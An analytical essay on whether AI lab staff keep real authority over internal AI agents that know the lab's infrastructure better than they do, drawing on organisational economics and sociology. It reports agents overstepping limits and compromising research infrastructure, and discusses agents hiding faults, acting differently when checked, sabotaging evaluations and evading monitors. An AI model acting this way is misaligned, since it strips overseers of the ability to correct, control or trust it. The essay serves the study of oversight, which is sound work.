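# Can AI lab staff keep real authority over AI systems that know the lab's infrastructure better than they do?

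## What do AI agents now do inside the labs that build them?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a code repository or a browser. A person gives the agent a goal, such as finding out why a program crashes, and the agent reads files, runs commands, checks the results and tries again until it finishes or gives up. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, sell agents to customers. They also use agents themselves, often with models not yet available to the public. Using an AI system inside the company that built it is called internal deployment.

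Much of that work goes into making the next generation of models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides a lab's work into engineering (writing code, keeping the infrastructure running, overseeing training) and research (deciding what to do), and describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its Claude models. Staff keep the right to approve, refuse or stop what the agents do. It is less clear how much control that right gives them once an agent knows the company's infrastructure better than the person who signs off.

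### The systems a lab runs on

The lowest layer of a lab's internal infrastructure is its computing clusters, halls of specialised chips wired together so that thousands can work on one calculation. Labs train new models and run finished ones on these clusters. Hardware and cluster engineers are responsible for the clusters, replacing broken machines and keeping the links between chips fast. The next layer is the job scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs, starts each job when its turn comes and restarts it after a fault. A platform team maintains the scheduler, while research managers decide how much capacity each project gets. Many jobs run inside containers, isolated software environments that limit what a program can access. The platform team usually maintains these too.

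The code is in a repository, a shared store that keeps every version of every file. Researchers and software engineers write to it, but each part normally has owners, and one of them has to approve a change before it is merged into the main version. A release pipeline then tests the merged code, builds it into a working program and puts the program into service, often on a few machines first. Release or reliability engineers run the pipeline and can halt it or go back to the previous version.

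All of this work involves credentials and logs. Credentials are the keys and passwords that let a person or program into a machine, database or repository, and the security team issues and withdraws them. Logs record what happened and when. On-call engineers read them to find breakdowns, and security staff to find intruders. Labs that run agents have added a monitor, an AI model that reads the record of an agent's session (the transcript) and flags whatever looks harmful. A safety or security team then decides what to do about the flags. Team names and responsibilities differ from lab to lab.

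Agents now work in most of these layers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of its research organisation's agents into six phases of AI development: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring of training runs had also grown notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output.

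Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that picked up those questions. OpenAI presents this as removing a bottleneck, and it does remove one. But it also means that researchers with broken jobs now often ask an agent instead of the engineer who runs the system, so that engineer may no longer hear what keeps breaking.

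### One repair, from alert to merged code

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a lab copies the results of its training runs every night into a table that researchers open in the morning. One night at 2 a.m., the export fails and the scheduler sends an alert.

A standing rule sends alerts of this kind to an agent, although the on-call engineer could get up and handle them. Somebody made the first human decision in this story weeks ago, by choosing which alerts agents may handle without being asked and which credentials they use. That person could have refused to create the rule and can still withdraw it.

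The agent reads the logs, goes through the previous day's code changes and finds that another team renamed a column, so the export program now looks for a name that no longer exists. To confirm this, it needs to read a database that its credentials do not cover, so it asks for access. A person may approve or refuse the request, if one is available. Often no one needs to be, because labs also use AI classifiers to screen agents' actions and block the risky ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes this practice. When a classifier screens the request, people have again made their decision earlier, by choosing what the classifier should block.

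Once it has access, the agent writes a fix on a separate copy of the code, runs the tests and submits the change with a one-paragraph summary. At eight, the owner of that code starts reviewing the summary and the dozen changed lines. She may approve the change, ask for revisions or refuse it. If she approves, the code merges and the release pipeline deploys it, though a release engineer can still halt the release. The agent then reruns the export, checks the row count against the previous night's and closes the alert. Someone with the right permissions could have ended the session or revoked the agent's credentials at any point in these six hours, and the owner can reverse the change even after it merges.

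That makes at least five places where a person can influence the repair, and the lab's staff formally control it from start to finish. The owner who approves it at eight o'clock has formal authority, the recognised right to decide. Whether she also has real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome, depends on how well she understands why the column changed its name and what else uses it.

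### How much the labs delegate

Agents now do a large number of small jobs like this repair. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to a company announcement cited by Pistillo and colleagues. In August, by Anthropic's count, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, compares employees' hours with those of interactive agents, which employees direct in a session. By August the agents' hours were six times the employees'. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports from the same study that agent hours overtook human hours in March and that the ratio later reached 19 to one in the research organisations. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number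 of code changes per engineer rose about fivefold.

OpenAI measures its agents' activity in agent workdays of eight hours each. Until June 2026 the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours than the humans worked. In mid-August the company counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and its follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration* (2026), put the figure at 5.7. Sources disagree about what the 5.7 is measured against. Pistillo and colleagues give it per workday of human labour, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026) gives it per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level of May. If a researcher works five days out of seven, Infobae's version comes to about eight agent workdays per human workday. On either reading, the agents ran for several times as many hours as the humans worked.

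Code share and hours don't show who was in charge of the work, so Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale rates each kind of research and development task from AL0 to AL5 ("AL" for automation level). Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* and Pistillo and colleagues both report the company's results. Where Anthropic gave only a total, the shares below are calculated by subtraction.

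| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People work without AI | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
| AL1, AL2 | AI gives lesser degrees of help | (included above) |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close direction; people make the calls and join the pieces | Over 64% |
| AL4, "AI leads" | AI does most of a task end to end from a high-level request; people supervise, correct and approve | 26% |
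| AL5 | AI works with full autonomy | None measured |

The AL4 share was below 1% in February, so it grew at least twenty-six-fold in six months. "Leads" is a strong word here, since a person still sets the task and approves the result, but the agent now makes the small decisions in between. In the overnight repair, the agent chose where to look, which explanation to believe and how to fix the fault, and that would count as leading. The share is also an average across the company. Pistillo and colleagues point out that agents may already lead every task in one line of research while people remain involved in most of the company's work.

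Agents often fail at the tasks they lead. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For building research infrastructure the rate was 43%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The idea that agents know the infrastructure better than staff do is therefore truer of diagnosing faults than of building the systems in which the faults occur. However, agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, perhaps partly because researchers changed which tasks they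 handed over.

OpenAI's research staff already value their coding agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The trade was hypothetical and people may overstate such preferences, but the answer suggests that staff see agents as more than a convenience.

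All these figures come from companies measuring themselves, each using its own methods. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures. The methods also add uncertainty. OpenAI, for example, used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded.

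The main outside check comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. For a study of early 2026, it had access to internal models and unpublished information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms that agents did significant engineering work at these companies and that, where progress is easy to verify, they finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were clearly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment. In November METR assessed Anthropic alone, using internal data and staff interviews, and estimated that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic redacted much of that report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating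 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can therefore confirm what kind of work agents do and how that work is changing with much more confidence than they can confirm any particular percentage.

People still make the largest decisions. At OpenAI, they set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the leading companies have delegated nearly all of the execution of work to AI, are quickly delegating the review of that work, and have delegated decision-making the least. At these companies, chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees make go or no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model.

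### Knowing, directing and stopping

"Losing control" of agents can mean quite different things, and staff could lose one kind of control while they keep another.

Lab staff could stop knowing what their agents are doing. This loss is the furthest along, and it can happen without bad intent, simply because agents produce so much. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have built tools that show them what the agents are doing, which helps but puts another layer of software between the person and the work. Safety staff read only a tiny fraction of transcripts.

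Lab staff could stop directing the work, that is, setting goals and choosing between courses of action. So far they have mostly kept this role, though agents are taking on more of it. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people contributed little besides the overall direction. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some researchers told the company they had developed ideas in conversation with its coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights, according to Infobae. Another researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead of agents in ideas for long.

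They could also lose the ability to stop an agent in time. Pistillo and colleagues recount an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, in which an agent overstepped its limits. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Labs can also stop agents more crudely. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the whole container service that it used for training. This did not require anyone to understand any single agent, but training computation fell sharply while teams rebuilt their ways of working.

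The code owner in the overnight repair could refuse the change without understanding it, just as a research manager can set a goal without knowing how the agents reached it. But neither can tell a good change from a bad one without understanding the work. An owner who cannot tell must either approve nearly everything or refuse nearly everything, and with thousands of agents waiting for an answer, refusing would hold up a great deal of work.

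## When does the right to decide stop being the power to decide?

Everyone at the lab agrees that the code owner may refuse the agent's overnight repair. But if she finds a dozen changed lines in the morning and doesn't know why another team renamed a column, she will probably approve the repair, and it isn't obvious that she is doing anything wrong. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole asked how a boss can keep the right to decide and still lose effective control over decisions. They had boards of directors, division managers and thesis supervisors in mind, and their answer depends on who knows what.

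### A boss who may not know

The model has a boss and a subordinate. Economists call them the principal and the agent, using "agent" for anyone who acts on someone else's behalf. The two can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects all look alike at first, and some would turn out badly enough that neither party would choose one blindly. Each party can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and learns the value of either all of them or none.

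- E is the chance that the principal becomes informed.
- e is the chance that the subordinate becomes informed.
- B is the principal's gain if her preferred project goes ahead.
- α (alpha) is congruence, the share of B that she can expect if the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead. In the simplest version, it is the probability that both prefer the same project, and a project that only he prefers is worth nothing to her.
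- g(E) is the principal's cost of becoming informed with probability E. It rises more and more steeply, because a first look is cheap and near-certainty is expensive.

Suppose that the principal holds formal authority. With probability E she is informed, picks her own favourite and gains B. With probability 1 − E she isn't. In that event the subordinate is informed with probability e and proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. If neither of them knows anything, nothing happens and she gains nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

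u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The middle term assumes that an uninformed principal approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes. She could choose a different project herself, but she can't tell the good ones from the harmful ones. She could also do nothing, which is worth zero to her. Approval is worth αB, which is more than zero even if α is only 0.1. So while she remains uninformed, she approves a subordinate's proposals even if they rarely serve her. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. In their model it is the best she can do, and it gives the subordinate real authority without any formal authority.

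She can still choose how hard to investigate. Raising E slightly gives her B in a few more cases, but in those cases she would have received αeB on average anyway, by approving. Each extra unit of E is therefore worth (1 − αe)·B, and she should keep investigating until the next unit costs that much. The paper leaves the cost function general. To get numbers, let the cost be c·E²/2, so that the next unit costs c·E, and set B/c = 1. Her best choice, taking e as given, is then E = 1 − αe.

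| Subordinate | e | α | Principal's best E | Share of cases the subordinate decides, (1 − E)·e | Principal's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half informed, moderately trusted | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 15% | 0.55 B |
| Well informed, moderately trusted | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 54% | 0.66 B |
| Well informed, highly trusted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 86% | 0.91 B |

The principal has the same formal right in all three rows. More than half of the shift in control comes from the subordinate's greater knowledge, before any increase in her trust. Her payoff rises by two thirds as her control falls. If she kept her old E of 0.70 with the well-informed, highly trusted subordinate, her payoff would be 0.73 B instead of 0.91 B. Lab staff who stop investigating good agents' proposals may simply be using their time well.

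Having many subordinates has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a boss who divides her attention among several of them. With ten subordinates of the half-informed kind and the same cost function, her best E for each falls from 0.70 to 0.07, and each now decides 47% of his cases instead of 15%. This happens because she has less attention for each of them, while their knowledge and her trust in them stay the same. Leaving aside the cost of employing them, her total payoff is still about six times what it was with one subordinate, so she would still choose to hire all ten.

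In a version of the model where the boss can investigate only after a proposal arrives, urgency also matters, because she investigates less the sooner the opportunity expires. Labs already feel this pressure. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Machines stand still while a reviewer works to understand a change, so faster agents raise c, which measures what the boss gives up to become informed. In the case of the half-informed subordinate, doubling c cuts E to 0.35 and raises his share of the decisions to about a third.

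### If the trust is mistaken

Suppose the principal believes α is 0.95 when it is really 0.5. She investigates as little as she would with a highly trusted subordinate, so E is 0.10. She expects to approve a proposal that doesn't serve her in about 4% of all cases, but she does so in 43%. Her payoff is 0.52 B instead of the 0.91 B she expected.

Her mistake about α accounts for about 0.09 B of that shortfall. Had she known the truth, she would have raised E to 0.53 and earned 0.61 B. The other 0.29 B is missing because the subordinate was never as useful as she thought. The loss from mistaken trust looks rather small, but only because of the assumption that a proposal that doesn't serve her is worth zero and never less.

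A bad change to a lab's infrastructure can do serious harm, such as corrupting months of results or opening the network to intruders. Suppose we extend the model so that each proposal that doesn't serve the principal does her harm L. Approving a proposal unread is then worth αB − (1 − α)L on average, which is positive only if α is greater than L/(B + L). If L equals B, α must be above 0.5. If L is nine times B, α must be above 0.9, and if L is ninety-nine times B, above 0.99. When L is nine times B, a principal who believes α is 0.95 expects to gain 0.5B from each unread approval. If α is actually 0.5, she loses an average of 4B on each.

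Aghion and Tirole note that formal authority becomes entirely ineffective in an uninformed principal's hands only because she prefers any relevant project to none. If one of the relevant projects would do damage, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate gives her information that rules that project out. This works if the information is hard, in their terms, meaning that she can verify it at once and at no cost. Soft information is only a suggestion. In the overnight repair, the agent's paragraph about the renamed column is soft. The row count is close to hard, because the owner can run it again herself, but it shows only that the export now works, not what else the change might break. Her right to refuse is most useful where she can ask for evidence of this kind, and much less useful if the agent also wrote the test that produces it.

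She also depends on the subordinate's willingness to explain. Aghion and Tirole use β (beta) for the share of his own benefit that he can expect when she gets her way. They find that he gains from having a better-informed boss only if β is greater than e. With a β of 0.6, he gains by explaining himself when e is 0.5 but loses when e is 0.95. The more he knows, the more likely he is to get his way if she stays ignorant, so he has less reason to help her unless their aims match almost exactly. An AI agent would lose by explaining only if it were misaligned, that is, if it pursued aims that its developer did not intend.

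### Experts who answered to amateurs

In *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Max Weber described the same imbalance in states. He wrote that a political master facing trained officials is a dilettante facing experts, whether the master is a monarch, a parliament or a people with the right to remove its officials. Few people have held more formal authority than Frederick the Great of Prussia, but his officials ignored his angry decrees to abolish serfdom, which they saw as an amateur's passing ideas.

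Weber's officials also protected their advantage by keeping what they knew secret far beyond what diplomacy or defence required, and by fighting every attempt by parliament to find things out for itself. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate behaves the same way once e exceeds β. But Weber denied that being indispensable is enough to give a group power, since slaves were indispensable wherever free people shunned work and yet had no power.

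In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the sociologist Michel Crozier studied the factories of France's state tobacco monopoly. Rules covered almost everything there, including who got which post, but machine breakdowns were unpredictable. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and they avoided writing down or sharing what they knew. Production workers therefore depended on them, and supervisors, who formally outranked them, couldn't judge whether a repair was necessary or how long it should take.

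In *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of the same book, Crozier generalises from his research that people have power over others to the extent that their behaviour is unpredictable and they control some source of uncertainty that matters to the common goal. So they try to become indispensable and keep their methods secret. He also observed that standardisation seems to go along with growing dependence on the few people an organisation can't do without, even though it ought to make the organisation less dependent on particular people. Whoever handles the exceptions matters more once everything else runs by rule.

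An AI lab is uncomfortably similar. Schedulers and release pipelines have automated most of its routine work, leaving the runs that fail for no apparent reason. The emptier office hours at OpenAI suggest that agents now diagnose many of these failures, which is moving the agents into the maintenance workers' position.

Subordinates can gain power over decisions without seizing it. David Mechanic's *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* (1962) explains how people near the bottom of a hierarchy, such as secretaries and hospital attendants, gain more power than their rank suggests. They control access to information, people and equipment, often because their superiors find the work tedious. A professor who leaves room bookings and supplies to a secretary soon has to ask the secretary for both. Labs hand night-time alerts to AI systems for much the same reason.

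David Hickson and colleagues developed such observations into a theory of departmental power in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971). They argued that a department is powerful if it copes with uncertainty for other departments, if many activities depend on its work and would suffer quickly if it stopped, and if nobody else can do that work. AI agents at the leading labs increasingly cope with uncertainty, and they work in most layers of the infrastructure. It is harder to say whether anybody could replace them, and on this point the comparison with human experts becomes less apt.

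### An expert that the lab can copy

A human expert can withhold knowledge from an employer, as the network administrator Terry Childs did when he refused to give San Francisco the passwords to its network. An AI agent has much less bargaining power, because the lab owns the model and can start thousands of copies, retrain it or bring back an older version. If agents record how they fixed each fault, the next copy can read the notes, and no single agent holds the know-how the way the tobacco monopoly's mechanics did. Individual agents look more like the workers in Weber's example, who were indispensable but had no power.

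But replacing one copy with another doesn't give the code owner back her power. She knows as little about the new copy's repairs as about the old one's, and she approves them for the same reason. Her power went to whoever understood the renamed column, and an agent can have that power without demanding anything or having a strategy. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of the same book, Crozier treats the members of an organisation as independent players, each with his own strategy. The maintenance workers fit this description, but even if an agent does not, the staff would be just as dependent on its knowledge.

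Bringing back an older model changes more, though perhaps not in the way staff would hope. Suppose the lab replaces an agent that has an e of 0.95 with one that has an e of 0.5, while the staff's E is still 0.10. The share of cases in which nobody knows what to do rises from about 5% to 45%. The staff could respond by raising E, but learning a system takes time. Hickson and colleagues use the department as their unit of analysis, which is useful here because a lab that can replace any one agent tonight may still be unable to replace what its agents do together.

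Congruence is also harder to assess. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed but mention that a boss might raise it through recruitment, training, career design and limits on what subordinates may do. A lab can train a model far more thoroughly than any employer can train a person, but it can't yet be sure of the result. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models deliberately made misaligned. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them.

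The staff could estimate α from the work itself, easily for some faults. If α were 0.5 for all kinds of proposals, a principal who looked into one proposal in ten would examine about five of the first fifty. The chance that all five suited her is 3%, so she would probably soon discover that her belief in 0.95 was mistaken. She could miss two kinds of agent. One serves her well on routine work but departs from her interests once in a thousand proposals, in a case that matters, and she has a one-in-ten chance of looking into that case. The other behaves differently when it expects a check, so she can't judge the rest of its proposals from the ones she examines. Human experts can deceive their bosses in both ways too, but a boss usually has some idea of what a human expert might want.

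Copies of a model can share a fault. If staff approve a hundred proposals unread, with an α of 0.95 and independent errors, about five will fail to serve the lab, and the chance of more than fifteen failing is well below one in a thousand. If one model wrote all hundred and is either congruent on all of them or on none, there is a 95% chance that every proposal is fine and a 5% chance that none is. The expected number of bad proposals is five in both cases, but a lab can absorb five scattered mistakes much more easily than a hundred at once. Real agents will fall between these cases, since copies of a model work on different tasks with different information.

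Retraining doesn't necessarily remove such a fault. Pistillo and colleagues warn that misaligned agents could influence the training of their successors or sabotage the evaluations meant to catch a problem, so that each more capable generation inherits the fault. They present this as a risk, not something that has happened. If it did happen, the lab would have to work out when the fault appeared and go back to a model from before then.

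The case for close checking is stronger with AI agents than with human subordinates, who lose interest when their boss is likely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole therefore argue that a boss sometimes gains by knowing less. They even conclude that a well-run firm is always overloaded, because a boss with no time to interfere leaves her staff a reason to show initiative. But there is no obvious reason why a coding agent would read fewer logs because a reviewer rejected its last change. More checking takes staff time and causes delay, but it probably doesn't discourage the agents.

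### Executives and the experts they cannot check

An easy objection is that people already govern experts who know more than they do. Chief executives can't check their engineers' calculations, ministers can't check their epidemiologists' work, and hospital boards can't perform surgery. If formal authority over better-informed experts has worked for centuries, a code owner who doesn't understand a renamed column doesn't pose a new problem.

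The reply has merit, but it overstates how well the arrangement worked. Aghion and Tirole start from the common observation that shareholders have little control over boards, that top executives may sway boards, and that executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Frederick the Great decreed an end to serfdom, but he couldn't check the work of his expert officials, and serfdom continued. Executives and rulers who did keep some real authority had supports that helped them keep it, and a lab has to work out which of these it can rebuild around AI agents.

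Of the supports for a manager's real authority, measured results carry over best to AI labs. Aghion and Tirole cite the business historian Alfred Chandler's account of General Electric in the 1980s. The corporate office largely left the managers of long-established businesses alone and controlled them through budgets and bonuses, but it stayed closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. A lab can treat agents the same way. Staff don't need to follow every step of a repair if the export fails visibly whenever the repair is wrong, but they need to follow work such as designing a safety evaluation, where a mistake might take months to show.

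Rulers also set experts against one another. Weber describes councils in which a monarch heard the responsible expert's position paper and the other members' reasoned votes before deciding. This let him use experts to check one another and gave him a picture of the whole. Labs can similarly use models from different developers or generations to check one another. Copies of the same model are less suitable because the reviewer may share the fault it is supposed to find. The councils were also slow, and according to Weber, they disappeared when rulers came to value quick, unambiguous decisions above thorough preparation. A lab with thousands of agents waiting for an answer faces the same temptation.

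The control that careers give over officials is harder to imitate with AI agents. Weber thought that a modern monarch had more power over officials than a feudal lord did, partly because candidates for promotion were always ready to replace an awkward official. Officials without private wealth could rarely afford to risk their posts. An AI agent has no salary or pension to lose. It can, in a sense, be threatened with retraining or replacement, but the threat can be carried out only if the lab discovers the fault. A misaligned agent that took such consequences into account would therefore have as much reason to hide the fault as to behave well.

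An engineer who falsifies a safety report can face a lawsuit or prison, but nobody can prosecute a model, so responsibility falls on the company and its staff. Aghion and Tirole discuss a growing view among legal specialists that liability should depend on how much real authority a superior has, so that a director or parent company bears more liability when it oversees fewer activities or fewer subordinates. This is fair to an overstretched director, but applying it to an AI lab would be perverse, because the company could reduce its liability by running more agents than its staff can follow.

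Executives also decide few things themselves, a habit worth copying. Firms have traditionally kept central control of long-term investment and union negotiations, where one division's preference could harm all the others, and left purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions. A superior can also let subordinates act first and overrule them afterwards, but only when letting the decision stand would do more harm than reversing it. If she deals with many subordinates over time, she can build a reputation for overruling them only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping, because the superior may know that another project would suit her better and still let the subordinate's choice stand.

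For a lab, deciding few things would mean that staff stop pretending to judge every merged change and spend the time on a short list of decisions that are hard to reverse. In the example of ten subordinates, the principal had 0.70 of attention to distribute, and by spreading it evenly she was informed in 7% of each subordinate's cases. She could instead be informed in 70% of one subordinate's cases, but she would then know nothing about the other nine.

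The leading labs have kept such a list, at least in practice, with model releases at the top. But an executive who decides on a release depends on the information she is given. According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents already generate data and environments for testing new models, and they summarise, filter and analyse the results. Weber thought an absolute monarch was in some ways weaker against his officials than a constitutional king, who could hear them criticised in public. The absolute monarch learned only what his officials told him. A chief executive who gets all her evidence through agents is in the same position, even if she has kept only a few decisions for herself.

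## Do agents need to run the infrastructure, or only to use it?

The agent that repaired the nightly export changed one program that runs on the lab's cluster. It did not change the repository's merge rules or the access system that decides which databases an agent may read. The code owner and the security team can enforce their decisions only through these systems. If the code owner rejects the repair, the merge rules keep it out of the main version. If the security team withdraws the agent's credentials, the access system blocks the agent.

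If the next fault is in the access system and an agent repairs that too, every later refusal of access will depend on code that an agent wrote and that staff may only half understand. Buck Shlegeris, the head of an AI safety nonprofit, distinguished between these two kinds of work in Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* (2025).

Agents that only use the cluster, as a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind does, submit jobs to the scheduler with a fixed set of permissions, and the infrastructure keeps each job away from anything those permissions don't cover. Agents that build the infrastructure rewrite the scheduler itself, the network routers, the drivers that connect the chips, and the operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what every other program on a machine may do. Shlegeris considers it dangerous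 even to let agents use the cluster, since an agent that produces training data, for example, can do harm without exceeding its permissions. Agents that build the infrastructure add a further danger, because a fault in their work can weaken the limits on all the other agents.

### Why a lab might let agents build

Shlegeris expects some of the pressure to come from computing power becoming scarcer relative to coders. He takes his numbers from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that imagines a leading lab in March 2027. The lab has seven times the computing power of 2025 and 200,000 copies of an AI coder, each thinking at thirty times human speed. That is equivalent to six million human coders, which by his rough count is ten thousand times as many as the lab had in 2025. Each of those six million would therefore have about a thousandth of the computing power that a coder had in 2025.

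Labs now use computing power freely to save researchers' time. For example, they repeatedly rebuild containers so that one researcher's software can't break another's. This isolation also improves security, because it stops colleagues from deliberately interfering with each other's work. If labour became plentiful and chips scarce, a lab might let many agents share one server, or even one user account, and leave them to resolve any conflicts. The lab would get more work from each chip, but staff would find it much harder to enforce rules about who may affect whose work, or to trace how information travelled between agents. This could happen without agents writing any new infrastructure, because the lab would only have to stop using protections it already has.

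At least one team at OpenAI has so far done the opposite. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an internal product for which agents wrote all the code. Each agent works on its own copy of the application, with its own logs, and the copy is deleted when the task is done. This isolation lets agents break and restart their copies without disturbing anyone. But the team grew from three engineers to seven, a much smaller group than Shlegeris has in mind.

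New hardware also requires new low-level code. Shlegeris points to networking equipment, which has changed a great deal to suit AI work. Customers can now program some routers, so labs will be running recently written code in places that matter for security.

Agents are already good at a related job, writing compute kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one calculation on a chip and are unrelated to the operating-system kernel. An expert needs two to eight weeks to adapt and tune one for a new platform, and a new generation of hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system of agents that cut this work from weeks to hours, even for Meta's own chips, which were missing from the models' training data. The agents could consult a knowledge base about the chips.

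A compute kernel affects how fast a calculation runs, not what a program may access, so Meta's agents are still users in Shlegeris's sense. However, Meta built the system because it had too many kinds of chip for its specialists to keep up with, and a lab could easily have the same problem with routers and drivers.

Agents might also rewrite existing infrastructure to make it faster. Shlegeris guesses that most gains in training efficiency will come from code that isn't critical to security, such as compute kernels and model designs, though he makes an exception for low-level network configuration. Google's results only partly support his guess. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the most promising ones become the basis for further attempts. The agent made one important compute kernel 23% faster,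 which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a better rule for Borg, Google's data-centre scheduler, and that rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

The scheduler, one of Shlegeris's examples of critical infrastructure, probably gave the bigger saving. It saved 0.7% of all Google's computing, while the 1% saving applied only to training Gemini. That 1% would amount to more only if training Gemini took up over 70% of Google's computing, which seems very unlikely.

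Finally, a lab might rebuild its infrastructure in a hurry to improve security. It may decide to rewrite everything because it fears that adversaries know of weaknesses in standard software. Shlegeris says employees of AI companies often propose this. A lab may also have to build or rearrange a data centre quickly to protect it physically, which could rule out an outside cloud provider and require a lot of new code.

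Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. The company also extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code by then, so agents may well have written part of these safeguards.

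Shlegeris says he is "quite unsure" how strong these pressures will be. He asked infrastructure engineers at AI companies, but most hadn't thought through a future with so many agents.

He also sees one way that abundant AI labour could improve security. Fine-grained permissions are tedious for people. An engineer who had to request access to each database table separately would lose hours every week, and would probably push for a broad role instead. An agent can easily make a thousand narrow requests, so a lab could set much stricter permissions for agents than its staff would tolerate for themselves. But somebody still has to decide whether to grant each request, and if that is a person, the reviewer takes on the tedious work.

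### Outsiders, insiders and agents

Companies protect themselves from their customers and from their own engineers in very different ways. Shlegeris gives the example of Facebook, where nothing a user types into a new post may reveal a stranger's private messages. Facebook enforces this with fixed, automatic limits, so nobody has to read the post and react correctly. Such limits suit a service with a vast number of users because each user needs only a few kinds of access.

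Facebook's engineers need far more access than its users. Some of them can reach the machines that hold users' data, and all of them write code that might do something it shouldn't. Companies therefore require two people to approve a sensitive command, and a second engineer to review code before it gets near private data. Companies can afford the human labour these checks require because they have far fewer engineers than users. The checks also work better on engineers because one caught testing the limits can lose his job or be arrested, so he gets few attempts, while an outsider can keep trying.

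The division has exceptions. Companies also employ people to investigate strange behaviour by outsiders, and they give engineers safe, ready-made commands so that fewer of them need full control of a machine.

To do an engineer's work, AI agents need something like an engineer's access, which is too varied for fixed limits to cover. But like customers, they also outnumber the staff. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents made one sensitive request a day, and two people spent five minutes each reviewing it, the company would need 625 full-time reviewers.

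Fixed rules and the labs' classifiers can take over many of these decisions, but they work best for requests that somebody foresaw. Debugging produces many unforeseen requests, like the overnight agent's request for database access.

Shlegeris found that security staff at AI companies often pictured agents as outsiders who would do everything through a small, locked-down set of tools. He suspects that this won't work in practice, because agents confined in this way couldn't do an engineer's job, but he isn't sure.

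### How administrators would divide the work

People who run corporate computer systems have replied to Shlegeris that much of this is routine. In a large company, an administrator with access to most systems ideally can't alter the logs of what he did or use the system that grants access. A different team runs both and has no access to anything else. Security staff can often read the records but have to ask the IT team to make changes. This separation of duties is meant to prevent anyone from both doing something and hiding it, or both granting a permission and using it.

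With separation of duties, the agent in the overnight repair could fix the export but couldn't edit its own session transcript or widen its own credentials. Administrators would also separate the machines that run the model from the machines on which the agent works. Any sign of the agent on the machines that run the model would then be a reason to investigate, as it would be with an intruder.

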